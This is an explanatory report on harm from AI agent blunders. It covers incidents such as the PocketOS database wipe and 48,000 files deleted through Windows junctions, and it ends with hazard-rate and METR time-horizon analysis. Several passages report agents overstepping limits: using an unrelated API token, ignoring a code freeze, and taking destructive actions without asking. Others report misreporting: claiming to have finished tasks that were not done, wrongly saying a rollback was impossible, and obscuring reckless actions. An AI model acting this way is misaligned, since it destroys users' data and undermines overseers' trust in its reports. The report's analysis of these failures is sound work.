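# Harm from Blunders and Compounding Errors in AI Agents

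## What is an AI blunder, and why treat it as a risk of its own?

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions such as editing files, running commands, sending messages or spending money. Suppose an agent deletes a company's customer database. It may have mistaken the database for a test copy that nobody needed, or it may have known what the database held and deleted it because the records were evidence of something it had done earlier. The command and the company's loss are the same in both cases, but the two agents call for different precautions and will probably do quite different things next.

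*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent assigned to fix a storage overflow runs a command that wipes the production database, the one that serves real customers. If the agent is still trying to free up space, the deletion counts as one bad action inside a legitimate task. If it has dropped the storage problem and adopted the destruction of data as its objective, the task itself has changed. Nobody could tell from the command alone which had happened. The innocent version has occurred at the software company PocketOS, where, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, an agent working in a test environment deleted storage that turned out to belong to the live database.

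An agent commits a *blunder* when it causes harm that it did not foresee and that serves none of its goals. The action itself may serve a goal, as when an agent deletes files to free disk space, even though the harm does not. An agent does *strategic harm* when it knowingly causes harm because the harm serves its goal, for example by destroying evidence. Words like "goal", "know" and "want" are shorthand for regularities in what a system does and do not imply consciousness.

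Much of the theory of AI risk starts from an *ideal optimizer*, an imagined agent that always picks the action that best serves one fixed goal. A *weakly optimizing agent* serves its goal only unreliably, because of confusion, forgetting or randomness. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask whether extremely capable models will fail by systematically pursuing goals nobody intended or by taking "nonsensical actions that do not further any goal". A highly intelligent agent can still be a weak optimizer. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the abilities of leading systems "jagged" because these systems can answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but still struggle to recover from basic errors in longer workflows.

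An agent includes both a model and a *harness*, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, permissions and retries. The harness limits the damage a blunder can do. For example, a model that confuses two databases can delete only those its harness lets it access.

Engineers design safeguards against a *threat model*, a description of who or what might cause harm, and with what abilities and aims. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish harms caused by misdirected competence from those caused by incompetence, and argue that work on one can interfere with work on the other. Training a model to hallucinate less (to produce fewer confident falsehoods) reduces harm from incompetence. But it also makes the system more competent, so a researcher who fears a takeover by a capable system with the wrong goals may not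 welcome it without specific countermeasures. A developer who groups both kinds of harm under "AI safety" can easily miss this conflict.

### Google DeepMind's four risk areas

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) is the most explicit attempt to treat blunders as a separate category. It sorts the dangers of advanced AI by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because harms that are alike in this respect tend to respond to the same countermeasures.

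| Risk area | What happens | Main driver |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without realizing it | The real world is complex |
| Structural risks | Many people, organizations or AI systems interact harmfully, and no single one is at fault | Incentives and culture |

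They define a mistake as a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm, where the system did not know that the outputs would lead to harmful consequences the developer did not intend. In their example, an agent running a power grid does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and burns it out, causing a power outage.

The definition depends on what it means for an AI system to know something, which Shah and colleagues interpret very broadly. They ask whether the reason for the harmful output was intrinsic or extrinsic to the system and its training. A reason is intrinsic if the system could in principle predict it, even if it could not put it into words. It is enough that researchers could train a probe, a small detector that reads a model's internal activations, to pick it up. A reason is extrinsic if it depends on surroundings the system had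 no information about. For example, if an AI tells a normally funny joke about death to a user who is at a funeral, it has made a mistake, because nobody had told it about the funeral.

This makes DeepMind's category narrower than the everyday idea of a mistake. A loan-screening model that has learned a bias against a minority group falls under misalignment, even though it isn't plotting anything. An agent that deleted the wrong database could also count as misaligned if its activations correctly represented that database as live, even if the deletion looked like confusion from the outside.

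The requirement that the sequence be short leaves another gap. Shah and colleagues included it to separate mistakes from structural risks, which build up slowly enough that people have time to step in. But an agent that makes forty small errors over a day's work, each resting on the one before, fits neither category well, because the sequence is long but a single agent is at fault. This would probably not trouble Shah and colleagues, who describe their areas as "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive" and expect many real scenarios to be mixtures. They set mistakes aside for the rest of their paper because they judge severe harm from them much less likely than from misuse or misalignment.

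### The disputed border with misalignment

Ozy Brennan argues in *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* that many failures that look like incompetence are really misalignment. Brennan imagines a military drone that shoots a child. The drone may be unable to aim or to interpret what its camera shows. Or it may have learned to shoot people in hats, because all the soldiers in its training data wore hats and all the civilians were bareheaded, and the child was wearing one. In that case, the drone is doing what its training taught it. Brennan explains hallucinations in the same way. Models learn to guess because training rewards a guess that turns out right and gives nothing for an honest "I don't know". Coding agents that rewrite a test suite until it passes have likewise learned to make tests pass, which is not quite the same as writing the code a user wants. The distinction matters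 for fixing the drone, because improving its aim would help if it shot the child through poor aim, but would make it more dangerous if it had learned to shoot people in hats.

The argument works well for the rewritten tests, where the agent gets the result that training rewarded. It works less well for deleted files, which Brennan also mentions. Deleting a user's documents seldom brings an agent any reward, and Brennan concedes that an agent sincerely trying to help may not understand that the user wants the files kept. One reader objected in a comment on the essay that if every departure from ideal behaviour is misalignment, then old-fashioned buggy software is misaligned too, and the concept loses what made it worth studying.

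A rough test for a blunder is whether the agent would have acted differently if it had known the fact it lacked. An agent that blundered would leave the database alone once it learned that the database was live, but the drone with the hat rule would still shoot a child it had correctly identified as a child.

The kind of fact an agent is missing also matters. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk on threat models, Dragan (2024) recalled once worrying that a robot told to clean a room would sweep away a house of cards because it didn't know anybody cared about it. Modern language models have that common sense, so Dragan now worries more about systems that understand what people want and pursue something else. This is a good reason to doubt ignorance of human wishes as an excuse, but a weaker reason to doubt ignorance of plain facts, because an agent can't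 use common sense about people to work out which of two similarly named servers is the live one.

An error is harder to classify as a blunder when the agent had the relevant information. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the PocketOS agent ran a destructive command despite instructions not to do so unless someone explicitly asked. It may have lost track of the rule, failed to recognize the command as destructive, or decided that finishing the job mattered more than the rule. In the last case, "blunder" understates the fault. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, with some awareness that these were transgressions. Such recklessness fits neither definition, because the agent knowingly crosses a line but does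 not want to cause damage. An agent can also deliberately hide what it did, even if it began with an innocent error. Anthropic's earlier *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes reckless measures on difficult tasks and, in rare cases with earlier versions of the model, what looked like an effort to obscure them.

Developers have not settled on a label either. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. It places this misunderstanding under "misaligned goals" and keeps "execution errors" as a separate category. The 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 lists under misaligned behaviour an agent that had permission to delete three virtual machines, could not find them, and ran a destructive cleanup on three others without asking. The card grades such behaviour from 0 to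 4. Level 3 means that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate the action and would strongly object to it. Only the level 4 definition includes a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI never observed the model acting on one. A level 3 action could therefore result from confusion, recklessness or something worse.

In July 2026, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI responded to several reports of deleted files in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). He said the model had made "an honest mistake" by deleting the user's home directory when it meant to set up a temporary directory. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* linked these deletions to the behaviour in the system card. OpenAI had therefore described closely related failures both as misalignment and as honest error. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counted roughly half as many flags for higher-severity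 misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This is an improvement, but it is unclear from the count alone whether Astra is less confused than its predecessor or better at respecting limits it already understood.

David Krueger raises a separate objection to the vocabulary in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). He argues that calling a disaster an accident absolves those who built and deployed the system, when they should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. He thinks "misuse" fits no better, because it suggests a villain, and hardly anyone wants to destroy the world. He expects most of the danger to come from ordinary selfishness and bad incentives, much as with climate change. Several readers defended the word "accident", pointing out that people speak of the Three Mile Island accident and that the commission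 that investigated it still assigned plenty of blame. Krueger replied that he was mainly objecting to treating accident and misuse as the only two options, and that in practice people who say "accident" tend to end up meaning "unforeseeable".

The defenders are right about how engineers talk, and Krueger is right about the temptation. Calling an action a "blunder" means that the agent did not foresee the harm, but leaves open whether its deployer could have. A company that gives an agent in a test environment the means to delete live data has made a decision that is separate from the agent's mistake.

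### Why the difference matters in practice

An agent that blunders is in some ways easier to guard against than one that schemes. It does not hide what it is doing, because it does not realize that anything is wrong. Dragan argues that models that have misjudged what people want will not conceal their actions, so people will have plenty of opportunities to correct them. Nor does a blundering agent plan ways around safeguards in order to do damage. However, threats do not deter it. A warning that anyone who deletes production data will be shut down has no effect on an agent that mistakes the data for a test copy.

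Dragan's reassurance depends on people having time to correct the agent, but some actions leave no time for that. An *irreversible action* is one whose effects are impossible or impractical to undo, and the first such action may also be the first sign that anything was wrong. Bengio and colleagues similarly warn that unreliability is more dangerous in agents because people have fewer chances to intervene before a failure does harm.

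A confused agent can also do things that no purposeful agent would. Someone guarding against an embezzler can work out that the embezzler needs access to the accounts, a way to move the money, and a bank that keeps running. A confused agent might delete the accounts, the backups and the files that its own task depends on. No adversary stood to gain from the cleanup of three virtual machines that the user had never named, so a defender who considered only what a clever enemy would want might not have thought to protect them.

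Blunders can cause serious harm in three ways. A single action can do all the damage, as when an agent wipes a live database. Errors can compound over a long task, because each step can fail or because one error makes later errors more likely. Failures can also be correlated, so that many agents fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, for instance because they all run on the same model.

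## How do confused agents come to take destructive actions?

The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 is unusually well documented because the customer and the hosting company each published an account. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* while the data was still missing. Abdelwahab responded on behalf of Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two have opposing interests, so the facts they agree on deserve more trust than either account alone.

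### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the service, when it ran into a mismatch in its login credentials. Instead of asking for help, as an engineer might have, it decided to delete a Railway volume, the unit of storage that holds a database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.

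To do that it needed an API token, a string of characters that works as a key when one program sends requests to another. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains, but the token also gave control over everything else in the company's Railway account. The agent used it to send a single request, `volumeDelete`, with the identifier of a volume. Railway's system accepted the token and immediately deleted the volume, which held the live database. By Crane's account, the whole thing took nine seconds.

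Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about why the token had so much access. Crane wrote that every Railway token effectively has full access and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but conceded that the company had not made the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access. By either account, PocketOS did not know what its token could do. Crane later accepted part of the blame. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) quotes his reply to a critic: "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer."

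Railway's design made the request more dangerous. Anyone who deleted a volume through the company's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. A Railway employee explained this difference in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, to another customer whose data had disappeared around 13 April. It is unclear whether an agent had requested that deletion too.

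Reports differ on the date of the PocketOS deletion and on how much the company lost. Crane's account puts the deletion on the afternoon of Friday 24 April, the day after a Railway announcement, and Live Science gives the same date. The OECD's incident monitor files the case under 27 April, in *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, but that was the following Monday, when the story was already public.

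At first PocketOS could restore only a three-month-old backup. On the Saturday, people arrived to pick up rental cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, in a post that Tom's Hardware reproduced. Abdelwahab also wrote that PocketOS had all its data back. But Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of data, and the OECD's entry, an AI-generated summary, lists "significant data loss". Both accounts match the situation on the Saturday and probably derive from Crane's first post. The later statements are more likely to be right, since Crane had no reason to flatter Railway.

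Crane wrote that Railway kept PocketOS's backups in the same volume as the data, so one request destroyed both. But according to Abdelwahab, the request made the backups look unavailable to the customer, while Railway kept separate copies at another site in case of disasters. PocketOS could not see those copies or restore them itself, and more than thirty hours after the deletion Railway still had not told Crane whether recovery was possible.

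### A deletion that went through the links

The PocketOS agent deleted something on its own initiative, but a false belief can also make a deletion go wrong when deleting is part of the job. In September 2026, a developer was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data. The instructions were to copy the necessary files, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) describes what followed in detail.

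Claude Code finished ten of eleven repair jobs without trouble. The last was to rebuild a test copy called the "mirror", which contained 614 Windows junctions. A junction looks like an ordinary folder but links to another place on the disk, and these linked to the developer's working files. When Claude Code cleared out the mirror, it treated the junctions as real folders and deleted the files they linked to. It removed about 55,550 files. Some 7,300 of them were meant to be deleted, and the other 48,218 belonged to the live project.

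The deletion also ruined the project's record in Git, the software programmers use to keep earlier versions of their work. Git stores an index of file names separately from the files' contents and history. Only the index survived, so Git could still list thousands of files that it could no longer restore. Claude Code then told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something, and disclosing the damage so quickly is more consistent with a blunder than with a scheme.

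The case rests on one person's account, a Reddit post that has since disappeared. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported it from that post, with "allegedly" in the headline. InternetUA and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* both relied on TechRadar. The mechanism is plausible, though, because long before AI agents, clean-up scripts were known to follow links out of the folder they were supposed to clean.

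### Four links in the chain

Both agents had a false belief about the world and more authority than the task required. Both used that authority to run an operation the user could not undo, and nobody checked the belief first. Other incidents follow the same pattern, though some show that it is less simple than it looks.

Agents often destroy data because they are wrong about which copy is the real one. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 deleted a live database it had mistaken for a test database, and the backups saved only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. In August, the same model wiped a developer's home directory after mistaking it for a temporary backup, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course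 site DataTalks.Club, described a related case in March 2026. Claude Code was using Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud servers according to a file that lists what exists. The agent was trying to remove duplicates, but the file it had loaded also listed the live course site, so Terraform removed the site and its database as well. The agent was wrong about what the file covered, and checking the servers listed there would have exposed the mistake.

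Abdelwahab blames the agents' poor grasp of context. A person knows that "production" and "staging" mean different things even when the software treats them identically, but an agent often does not. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) adds that a human hesitates before a bad command, while an agent calls the next tool. This explanation has some merit, but it also shifts blame away from Railway, whose API ran the command. Engineers deleted the wrong databases before agents existed. The PocketOS request identified the volume only by a code beginning `3d2c42fb`, which would not have told a human that the volume was live either.

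An agent with more authority than its task requires can do serious damage when it acts on a wrong belief. Claude Code needed to delete files only inside the mirror, but it could also delete the developer's originals. In October 2026, a Swedish television production reportedly lost the finished edit of a whole season weeks before its release, after someone gave an unsupervised agent access to the production server. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* puts the loss at months of work. This case happened outside the software business, where people may be less used to keeping test copies separate from live ones.

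At PocketOS, the agent had also gone looking for its extra authority. It mistakenly believed the deletion would affect only staging, which explains why the deletion seemed harmless but not why the agent used a key that nobody had given it. Using the key looks more like recklessness than confusion, and the same incident can involve both.

Whether an operation is irreversible can depend on who holds copies of the data and whether anyone knows about them. PocketOS's data seemed lost for three days. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database despite an instruction to freeze all changes. The agent then told him that he could not roll the database back, but he tried anyway and it worked. If he had believed this second error, the data would have stayed lost.

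Asking for confirmation does not always stop a confused agent from taking a destructive action. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran AI agents on separate virtual machines for two weeks in February 2026, with email accounts, chat and unrestricted access to the command line, while twenty researchers interacted with them and tried to make them fail. One researcher got an agent called Ash to keep a fictional password secret, and later pressed it to delete the email that contained the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting the entire email account, which it called the "nuclear" option, and asked the researcher to confirm. The researcher did not own the agent or the account and had no right to approve the reset, but confirmed it anyway. Ash lost access to its own mail and did not properly verify that the secret was gone.

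The chain of false belief, excess authority, irreversible operation and missing check is useful for locating the points at which somebody could have stopped the harm. It can't be used to estimate how often agents hold false beliefs, or how often a check catches one, because people tend to write about deletions that did damage, and nearly every such story will include an irreversible operation and a missing check. Only the false belief distinguishes a blunder from deliberate harm, since the other three would also help an agent that meant to do damage, and it is the hardest of the four to observe.

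### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

The most obvious way to find out what an agent believed is to ask it, as Crane did. The agent replied that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, without checking whether staging shared the volume with another environment or reading Railway's documentation. It added that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane presented this as "the agent on the record, in writing". PC Gamer took it to mean that the AI had knowingly broken its guidelines.

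Neither reading is safe to assume. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, given the text so far. When Crane asked his question, that text probably included the task, the rules, the command and a report of its effects. The model had no reliable way to replay the computation that produced the command. It could write an explanation that fit the transcript, but so could an outsider with the same transcript. Live Science also points out that agents can be sycophantic, and an angry founder would expect a contrite list of failings.

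Parts of such a statement can still be useful because an engineer can check them against the log, such as whether the agent opened Railway's documentation or asked for permission. But no log entry corresponds to "I guessed," and the agent might have written those words whether it had considered the risk and misjudged it or had never considered the question of scope.

The agent may also have exaggerated its defiance in the confession. The rule it quoted against itself forbids destructive *git* commands unless the user explicitly asks for them, and a request to delete a cloud volume is not a git command. Afterward, the model read the rule as covering any destructive act, which is surely what the rule's author would have wanted, but nobody knows whether it read the rule that way before the deletion, or considered it at all.

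Agents' reports about their own actions are unreliable in simpler matters too. Shapira and colleagues found several cases in which an agent said it had completed a task when the state of the computer showed it had not. If an agent can be wrong about whether it deleted a file, its explanation of why it did so deserves at least as much suspicion. An experiment would provide better evidence. Researchers could restore the agent to the moment before the command, run it many times, and change one thing about its situation to see whether it still issues the command.

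### Three possible causes, and how to tell them apart

A critic of *The Hot Mess of AI* has sketched such an experiment. The paper, by Hägele and colleagues, examines whether capable models fail systematically or at random. The critic argues that the paper treats incoherent behaviour as one thing when at least three different failures could produce it.

An agent may lose information during a task. A warning it read near the start may no longer affect what it does thousands of words later, and a harness that compresses long conversations may drop the warning altogether. Repeating the warning immediately before the decision tests for this. If the agent then behaves well, it already had the right knowledge and priorities but had lost track of the warning.

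An agent may also never check for danger. One command or question would reveal the crucial fact, but without it the fact never enters the conversation, so there is nothing to repeat. The natural intervention is to make the agent inspect its target before it acts, then see whether it still goes ahead. The case of the 48,000 files looks like an example, because checking the folders' properties would have shown that they were links. One reader of the critic's argument observed that when people fail to check like this, others call them reckless and, in serious cases, sue them.

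Finally, an agent may recognize the danger but give it too little weight. Because the agent has already considered the relevant facts, a reminder or an inspection would not change the outcome much. Only this failure calls for better training in what the agent should value.

Researchers might also be able to distinguish these cases with attribution graphs, which trace how much each of a model's internal features contributed to an output. If the agent lost track of the warning, features related to safety should be strongly active where the warning appears but have almost no effect on the decision. If it never looked for danger, those features should remain inactive throughout. If it misjudged the danger, they should be active at the moment of decision but outweighed by competing features.

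The critic expects lost information to account for most of the incoherence that Hägele and colleagues measured, and misjudgement to be the rarest of the three causes, but this is untested. The argument for it is that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer, which would be expected if models lose information as they go. But a longer task also gives an agent more chances to skip a check, so failure to look could produce much the same trend.

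The interventions are also hard to interpret, because a reminder just before a dangerous command might make any agent more careful, even one that would not otherwise have checked. A fair experiment would need a comparison group of agents given an equally long general warning that omits the specific fact. The difference between the two groups would show how much the lost information mattered.

The PocketOS deletion could fit any of the three. The agent's own explanation favours a failure to look, but that is only slight support.

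### How often does it happen?

Users have continued to report losing files to AI agents. In March 2026, several users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, described losses in a forum thread, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*. One had asked Codex to remove unnecessary files from a project folder, and it began deleting files across the whole drive, about 700 GB of them. In August, a developer who was testing safeguards against deletion lost a 700 GB home directory to Claude, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. In November, a law professor lost a year of lecture notes after asking Claude to renumber pages, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. Most of these accounts come from the people who lost the files.

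A list like this shows that the problem is not confined to one company or one kind of user. It cannot give the *hazard rate*, the chance that a run (or a single step) ends in an irreversible harmful action. The number of published incidents depends on three quantities:

published incidents = number of runs × hazard rate per run × share of incidents that people publish

Only the number of publicly reported incidents is known, and that isn't enough to calculate the hazard rate per run. Suppose ten deletions are reported in a year. If agents made a million runs and every victim went public, the hazard rate is 1 in 100,000. If they made a billion runs and only one victim in a hundred went public, there were 1,000 deletions, and the rate is 1 in a million. Reports can also rise while agents become safer, if use grows faster than the hazard rate falls. A long list of incidents with Claude may mean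 that Claude is careless, or that many programmers use it.

Users also sometimes blame an agent for damage it didn't cause. One user accused Claude Code of repeatedly wiping uncommitted work, but later traced the losses to one of their own tools, which was running on the same machine.

Developers' tests can measure how often a model takes destructive actions, because the testers know how many times they ran it. OpenAI introduced one such test with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, to check whether training had made the model less likely to take these actions. OpenAI had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt them when they came across edits that the user had made while the models were working. It therefore trained the new model alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits in place.

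Anthropic's figures come from tests in Claude Code in which the model has to continue text supplied by the testers, called a prefill. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the results as ranges. OpenAI built a third test after an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. It checks whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on.

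| Test | Failure rate of earlier models | Failure rate of newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, destructive actions | 34%, then 24% (earlier Codex models) | 12% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
| Anthropic, destructive behaviour in Claude Code after a prefill | 40–48% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 18–25% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| OpenAI, going beyond the authorized target | 48% (GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards) | 0% (GPT-6 Astra) |

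The newer model did better every time, usually by about half or more. In browsing and office settings, too, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra includes unauthorized transactions, data loss and excessive access in that category, so the result, like OpenAI's count of flags in coding tasks, does not separate blunders from disregard for limits. The test of authorized targets mainly measures respect for limits, and an agent that stays within its permissions can still delete the wrong folder. A score of 0% is also stronger evidence when there are more trials. With 100 trials, for example, a model that fails 3% of the time has roughly a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect score.

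These percentages overstate the risk in ordinary use, because the testers chose situations in which a destructive action is tempting, and most real tasks contain no such trap. The hazard rate is roughly the chance of meeting a trap multiplied by the chance of falling into it. If one run in 5,000 contained a trap and the agent fell into 12% of them, it would do damage about once in 42,000 runs. The one-in-5,000 figure is invented, and developers cannot learn the real one from their tests.

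Monitoring models at work comes closer to supplying it. According to the same summary, Anthropic's automated monitoring of Mythos Preview found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single response, and a long task may need hundreds. At exactly 0.01%, a task with 200 completions would have about a 2% chance of at least one circumvention, if the events were independent. But circumventing a restriction differs from making a blunder, and a monitor designed to detect forbidden behaviour could easily miss an agent that deletes the wrong files with full permission.

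Academic researchers have so far done more to show that such failures happen than to measure how often. Shapira and colleagues say they did not try to estimate failure rates, because a single counterexample is enough to demonstrate a vulnerability. Most of their agents' actions also followed a human request. For example, the agent Ash reset its email account only after someone had pressed it to get rid of a message. An experiment on unprompted damage would give agents many ordinary tasks and access to valuable data, then count how often they destroyed some of it.

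## How do small errors add up over a long task?

A long task gives an agent many chances to make a mistake, and one mistake near the end can ruin all the earlier work. Claude Code had finished ten of its eleven repair jobs without trouble before it deleted a developer's 48,000 files.

In the simplest model, a task consists of n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the agent completes the task with probability pⁿ. Turning the formula around gives the longest task it can complete at a chosen success rate s:

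n = ln s / ln p

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps at even odds | Steps at 99% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 | 100 |

An agent that makes an error once in a thousand steps has about a 50% chance of completing nearly 700 steps without one, but if its user needs 99% reliability, it can complete only about ten.

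Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that this formula, usually cited as bad news for agents, also means that small gains in single-step accuracy can let a model complete much longer tasks. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy on single steps can complete tasks ten times as long. Tests made up of short questions can therefore make progress look slow even as agents become much more useful.

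Failing to finish a task is different from doing damage. Many failed runs leave behind only some code that doesn't work, and the user tries again. An agent can also complete its task and destroy something valuable on the way. Damage therefore needs its own number, the hazard rate per step, h. The chance of at least one irreversible harmful action in n steps is:

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

If the hazard rate h is 0.0001 per step, a run of 10,000 steps has a 63% chance of at least one irreversible harmful action. Reducing that chance to 1% would require an h of about one in a million. An agent that takes ten times as many steps needs a hazard rate about ten times lower to keep the risk per task the same.

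Both formulas assume that every step carries the same risk, whatever happened before it. Data on real agents can test this.

### The half-life of an agent

The best-known data come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) compared agents' success on tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with the time skilled people needed for the same tasks. A model's 50% *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it does not measure how long the agent can work alone, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

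Toby Ord of Oxford University noticed that a simple rule fitted these results about as well as METR's own curve. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute a person would need for the task. This is the pⁿ model with human minutes in place of steps, so the success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day job has a 25% chance on a two-day job, because it has to get through both days without failing.

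Under this rule, an agent's 80% horizon, the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, should be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about one-seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. That is about a quarter, which Ord thought was within the margin of error. But across models, Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so the rule somewhat overestimated agents' reliability on shorter tasks.

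Horizons have since grown much longer. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, warned against taking the figure literally, because METR's task set had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. By May, METR was labelling every measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

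METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Drawing on reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the update adds much longer tasks, and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months for the length of tasks that models can finish, about half the seven months that Kwa and colleagues originally found. This trend is more certain than any single model's time horizon. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error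 in those times as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A week-long horizon at even odds is compatible with very little reliability. How little depends on whether the hazard really is constant, and Ord has changed his mind about that. In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data:

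chance of success = exp[−(t/λ)ᵏ]

Here t is the length of the task, λ sets the overall scale, and k determines whether the hazard stays constant (k = 1), falls over time (k < 1), or rises (k > 1). Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

The table applies both curves to an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

| Required success rate | Longest task if the hazard is constant (k = 1) | Longest task if k = 0.6 |
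|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |

Nobody has measured the 99% horizon, the length of task an agent completes 99% of the time. METR doesn't report it because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Ord notes that the type of curve METR uses fits slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times longer. Somebody deciding whether to leave an agent alone with valuable data would want to know about success rates of 99% and above, but the existing measurements offer almost no guidance at that level.

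### Do agents really get safer as they go?

The hazard can fall over a long task even if no agent gets any safer. It would be good news for long tasks if the hazard fell because agents that survive the first few hours have understood the problem and are less likely to fail in the next hour.

Suppose half the tasks in a test carry a 10% risk of failure per hour and the other half carry a 50% risk. At the start, the average risk is 30% per hour. After five hours, the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks, so the tasks still in progress are mostly easy ones. The average risk has dropped to 12%, even though the risk within each task never changed. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

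Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that if tasks can differ in difficulty in any way at all, neither of the two usual kinds of time-horizon curve can rule out a hazard that rises during each task, however precisely the curve is measured. Hamilton's values of k therefore set only a lower limit on the true value.

Tasks of the same length differ a great deal in how hard they are for AI. METR reports that on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that difficulty for AI doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes people. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so difficulty rises much less between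 3 and 30 minutes than between 30 minutes and 5 hours.

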